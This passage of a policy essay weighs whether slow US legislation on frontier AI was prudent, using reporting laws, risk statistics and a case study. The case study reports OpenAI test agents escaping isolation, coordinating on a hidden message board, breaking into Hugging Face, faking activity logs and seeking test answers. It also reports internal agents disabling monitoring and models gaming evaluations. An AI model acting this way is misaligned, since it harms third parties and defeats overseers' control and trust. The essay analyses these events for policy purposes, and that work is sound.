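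Emergency orders appeared in the FRONTIER Act after the June shutdown and the July break-ins, which fits the sponsors' account, although sponsors have an obvious reason to mention incidents that help their case. Outside criticism explains the changes to preemption better than the incidents do, since neither event showed that state reporting laws were useful. Politics probably mattered too. The proposals without preemption came after Democrats had won control of both chambers, and none of them has the July bill's even mix of Republican and Democratic sponsors. Jay Obernolte, the July bill's lead Republican, has not formally joined Trahan's revision. If the later proposals are much less likely to pass, that could outweigh any additional good they would do as law.

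Most of the useful criticism came in the seven weeks after the June draft gave people a specific text to examine. That supports taking a few months over a bill, but does little to justify the years without one. If Congress had enacted a reporting duty in 2024, legislators could still have spent the summer of 2026 arguing about preemption and emergency powers, with a better record of what had gone wrong.

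## What evidence could settle the question

Nobody can check directly whether a reporting duty enacted in 2024 would have left Congress better informed two years later, because Congress never enacted one. Every judgment about legislative slowness has this difficulty, since it compares what happened with what would have happened under a statute that did not pass.

### Why there is so little evidence

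Researchers often study a law's effects by comparing places that have it with places that don't, but those places differ in other ways too. California has both a frontier AI law and an unusually large share of the developers, so a difference between California and another state might have nothing to do with the law.

State laws also affect companies elsewhere. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's SB 53 was explicitly meant to reach beyond the state's borders, and anyone can read the safety plans that companies publish to comply with it. No state is therefore a clear example of what happens without a law. Tools for comparing policies do not help much either. Carvão and colleagues' instrument scores how strongly a proposal emphasizes aims such as safety or national security, but does not assess whether the proposal would work.

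Disasters are also rare, and a short record without one reveals very little. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe has been the same, *p*, in each of the four years since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The chance of getting through all four without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)<sup>4</sup>. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out a value of *p* only if it would give the actual record less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. The highest value they cannot rule out is:

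*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 0.53

Four years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to about 53 percent. The real chance may be far lower, but the record alone cannot rule out one that high. It would take a 29-year record without a catastrophe to lower the upper limit to 10 percent, and a record of about 300 years to lower it to 1 percent.

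It is even harder to tell whether a law works. Suppose a statute either cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, which would be a great achievement, or does nothing. Four years without a disaster are 96 percent likely if the statute works and 92 percent likely if it does nothing. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely would be only 51 percent confident after four such years that the statute worked.

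A quiet record counts against very high estimates. Someone undecided between a yearly chance of 20 percent and one of 0.1 percent should be about 71 percent confident in the lower figure after four quiet years. But that assumes the chance stays constant, and models in 2026 can do things that models in 2022 could not.

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they could provide better statistics if companies reported them, but for the most part companies have not had to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that the lack of incident reporting makes it hard to tell how well companies' safety practices reduce risk. Some of the evidence is therefore missing because legislatures have not required it.

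### How much proof to ask for

When evidence is this thin, the decision to legislate depends largely on how much evidence legislators demand. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the frontier AI bill SB 1047, calling the dangers it was meant to address "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that AI rules should be based on empirical evidence, and commissioned a group of experts to advise the state.

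*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that policy should follow evidence but defines evidence broadly. Medicine can often rely on randomized trials, but the science of testing AI is immature, so the report counts as evidence any systematic analysis that considers emerging science and the wider context. It also recommends policies that would produce better evidence for later decisions.

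Four months earlier, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had argued more sharply that the available evidence is biased toward harms that companies choose to disclose and harms that researchers find easy to measure. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. An unprecedented harm leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the formula above, nine successes cannot rule out a 28 percent chance of failure on each flight.

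Casper and colleagues also described how tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to put off regulation. They pointed out that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not list.

The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for proof, but it does not show that the demand is wrong. Tobacco companies disputed harm that scientists had already documented, and no comparable studies exist for an AI catastrophe. New evidence showed that the fears about recombinant DNA in the 1970s were exaggerated.

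Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels concerns process. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to hurry with a process rule that would supply the evidence. They listed 15 such process measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted 14 of them at least in part, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

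Casper and colleagues went too far in calling the cost of a process rule practically negligible. Registering a model costs very little, but yearly outside assessments cost more, and they would delay products if release depended on them. Opponents also worry that disclosure rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues replied that this would happen only if the disclosed information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of gathering evidence.

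By mid-2025 both sides wanted rules that produce evidence, so they were closer than they appeared. They still disagree about how much proof restrictions need. In Fagan and Khan's model, a law that costs little is justified at a much lower hazard than a costly law with the same benefit, so a legislator can reasonably ask for much less proof before passing it.

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The review takes no position on policy, but two of its findings count against waiting. Developers keep much of the important information to themselves, so waiting will not be enough to bring it out. Testing models before release has also become less reliable, because models increasingly recognize when they are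 being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. This has made the results more uncertain, whereas the economic case for waiting assumes that uncertainty will fall.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A single incident can show which of the proposed duties would have made a difference, but it can't establish how often a law would help. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, AI agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a secret message board and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

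According to Xinhua, Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the test answers. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Hugging Face had publicly described the attack by July 16, KQED reported. OpenAI announced its own part in it five days later (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

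California's SB 53 had been in force since January, but a state emergency official told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* lists the kinds of incident companies must report, most of which require actual harm. A summary by METR (2026) shows that the law covers autonomous cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk, but only if they do enough harm to count as a catastrophe. The break-in was this kind of attack but did far too little harm to qualify.

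Another category, covering models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, seems a closer fit because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But Mission Local describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, and this incident began during one. The Institute for Law & AI considered it "far from clear" that the break-in would have triggered the reporting duties in California, New York or Illinois.

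The table gives a judgment on five duties that legislators had enacted or proposed before July 2026, assuming that each had been in force.

| Duty | What became of it | Prevented the break-in? | Shortened it? | Revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents that cause serious harm | In force in California | No | No | No, according to state officials |
| Report events that show an increased risk of serious harm | In New York's original bill, later amended | Possibly, through earlier warnings | Unlikely | Yes |
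| Yearly outside audits | In California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Possibly | Unlikely | Perhaps, at the next audit |
| Ability to shut a model down | In SB 1047 | No | Only if somebody had noticed | No |
| Whistleblower protection | In force in California | Possibly, if an employee had reported earlier problems | Unlikely | Possibly |

A reporting duty would have added little to public knowledge of the July attack, since both companies described it within days, but it might have mattered more in May. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity that month, and Reuters later linked the company to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents took over a German website. New York's original bill covered events that had not yet done harm, including a model acting without a user's request or "escaping", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law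 Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Under a duty like that, officials could have questioned OpenAI weeks before July, though they might not have understood the answers.

A shutdown switch would have helped little, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Audits might have exposed the test environment's weak isolation, but only if they had started in time. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 included audits, but they would not have begun until 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

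OpenAI's repairs suggest which measures would have had the best chance of preventing the break-in. The company said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. Nearly all the frameworks that CSIS compared require security measures, such as protecting model weights against unauthorized access, but keeping outsiders away from a model is a different problem from containing it. A statute specifying how to isolate a test would also have been the kind of technical rule most likely to become outdated. Monitoring has limits too. Boone notes that California's lawsuit cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

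State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes it would have covered the incident. But he is defending his own bill, and even if it had covered the incident, it might not have prevented it. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, said they had no regrets. Khanna thinks federal regulation would be better, but none was in place in July.

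*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". If a court agrees, it will be harder to argue that nobody could have written a useful rule in time. But legislators in 2024 could not see the internal records that OpenAI could see in May 2026.

The public evidence is too weak to say more about prevention. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, ending on July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards and response worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry would have to establish, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the planned fixes would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. No voluntary arrangement has produced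 such an inquiry yet, though California's lawsuit may force OpenAI to release some of the evidence.

The break-in is therefore fairly good evidence that the lack of a broad reporting duty was harmful, but weak evidence that any statute likely to pass would have stopped it. It also gives critics of early legislation an example, since California had legislated and its definition still did not cover a major incident within seven months. But a lack of foresight was not legislators' main problem, because New York's original bill already had a broader definition in 2025.

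### A warning with a deadline

Dated predictions are useful evidence because nobody can adjust them afterward. On October 31, 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* called on governments to act within eighteen months, a period that ended in April 2026. The company considered this urgent because its own and other models were improving so fast. In one year, the best score on a test of real programming problems had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent.

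Anthropic's forecast about hacking was right. In 2023 it said that models might pose real cyber risks within two to three years, and in 2024 it said the danger was substantially closer. In the month its deadline expired, the company gave Mythos a limited release. The model had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The break-in at Hugging Face followed three months later. But Anthropic was not an independent forecaster, because it built the model that provided the strongest evidence for its forecast.

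The biological forecast is harder to score. In 2024 Anthropic thought that models gave only a small advantage over existing tools but that the advantage was growing fast. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These precautions are consistent with the forecast but do not confirm it.

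Anthropic also doubted that Congress would move fast enough and suggested state laws as a backstop. Both judgments hold up well, since Congress had passed no general law on frontier developers by April 2026, while California and New York had. The company's warning that delay might end in "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" was half right. The June shutdown of Anthropic's own models, six weeks after the deadline, was hasty and poorly explained, but it was an executive action, and the bills Congress was considering by December had gone through months of revision.

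The central claim, that the "window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast", cannot be checked, because Anthropic never said what would show that the window had closed. In June 2026, after the deadline, it was still asking governments to act. It now called for legal authority to block dangerous deployments, in addition to the transparency and incentives it had proposed in 2024. This could mean that delay had made stronger measures necessary, or that the company had learned more and changed its mind.

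The warning was therefore largely accurate about technology and Congress. It is much weaker evidence that a law passed by April 2026 would have made people safer, which is what defenders of delay dispute.

### What would count for each side

Either side can explain almost any result after the fact. If a legislature amends a new law within a year, critics can say the law was badly written, and supporters can say it was easy to correct. It would help if both sides said in advance what they expected. The table lists four observations that could help decide between the two views.

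| Observation | Would suggest that slowness was a safeguard | Would suggest that slowness was a failure | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often early laws need repair | Serious errors stay in force for years | Legislators fix errors before they do much harm | New York and the EU amended their laws quickly, but California's incident definition is still narrow |
| Preventable incidents | Investigators find that the proposed duties would have changed nothing | Investigators trace harm to a precaution that a stalled bill required | The July break-in is unresolved |
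| Compliance cost and market entry | New developers give up or stay small to avoid the duties | Costs are small and newcomers keep arriving | No good measurements for frontier laws, and privacy law is an imperfect guide |
| Whether delay produced knowledge | Later bills are better because of facts that emerged during the wait | The useful facts came from incidents, or from laws passed elsewhere | Mixed, since criticism of a published draft improved the federal bills within weeks |

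The row on knowledge bears most directly on the economic case for waiting, which holds only if Congress learns something it could not have learned faster by legislating. Delay would bring a gain if, for example, Congress dropped a harmful provision in 2027 because of research that required no statute. But if Congress wrote a better incident definition because New York's reports exposed a gap, most of the credit would belong to New York's legislature, which acted.

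The row on repair needs a time limit to be a fair test. Two years from the first clear evidence of an error would be reasonable, since it gives legislators at least one full session to respond. For SB 53's incident definition, that evidence appeared in July 2026, so the deadline would be July 2028. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened, so California legislators will have few excuses if they miss that deadline.

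### Results due soon

New York's incident reporting duty begins on January 1, 2027. The number of reports will mean little alone, because the office may receive none if companies are careful, if they fail to report incidents, or if the definition of an incident is narrow. A better test is to compare the reports with what companies publish voluntarily. The gap could be large, since OpenAI had not made public most of the loss-of-control incidents it acknowledged to California investigators. If New York learns of many serious incidents that companies had not disclosed publicly, the country probably lost something by not requiring reports earlier. If the reports only repeat public announcements, people who thought a new duty was unnecessary will have a stronger case.

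The comparison also has to include incidents revealed by lawsuits, journalists or outside evaluators. If those sources keep finding serious incidents that were never reported to New York, the law's definition is wrong or companies are ignoring the law. This is already a problem in California, where the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

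Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, should provide some of this evidence. If auditors find that companies regularly break their own published safety plans, disclosure alone was too weak and the years without audits did harm. If companies comply well but the audits are expensive, opponents of mandatory audits will have been at least partly right. An audit that only checks whether a company follows its plan can still miss the main problem, which is whether the plan works. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) objects that SB 53 has companies describe their precautions without proving that they work, and says that such a law would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster.

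Europe's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. OpenAI reported the July break-in to the office, although Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* questions whether the law clearly required it. If the office makes a developer correct a dangerous practice before anyone is hurt, that will be some of the best evidence that the United States should have legislated sooner. The case for waiting would be stronger if arguments over what the act covers dragged on for years, or if companies withheld useful models from Europe with no visible gain in safety.

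Most of these results will arrive in 2027 or later, and the first Illinois audits will come after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers. If that forecast is right, much of the evidence will come too late to guide the most important decisions. The evidence could still arrive in time if progress is slower, provided New York, Illinois and the EU keep their laws in force long enough to produce it.
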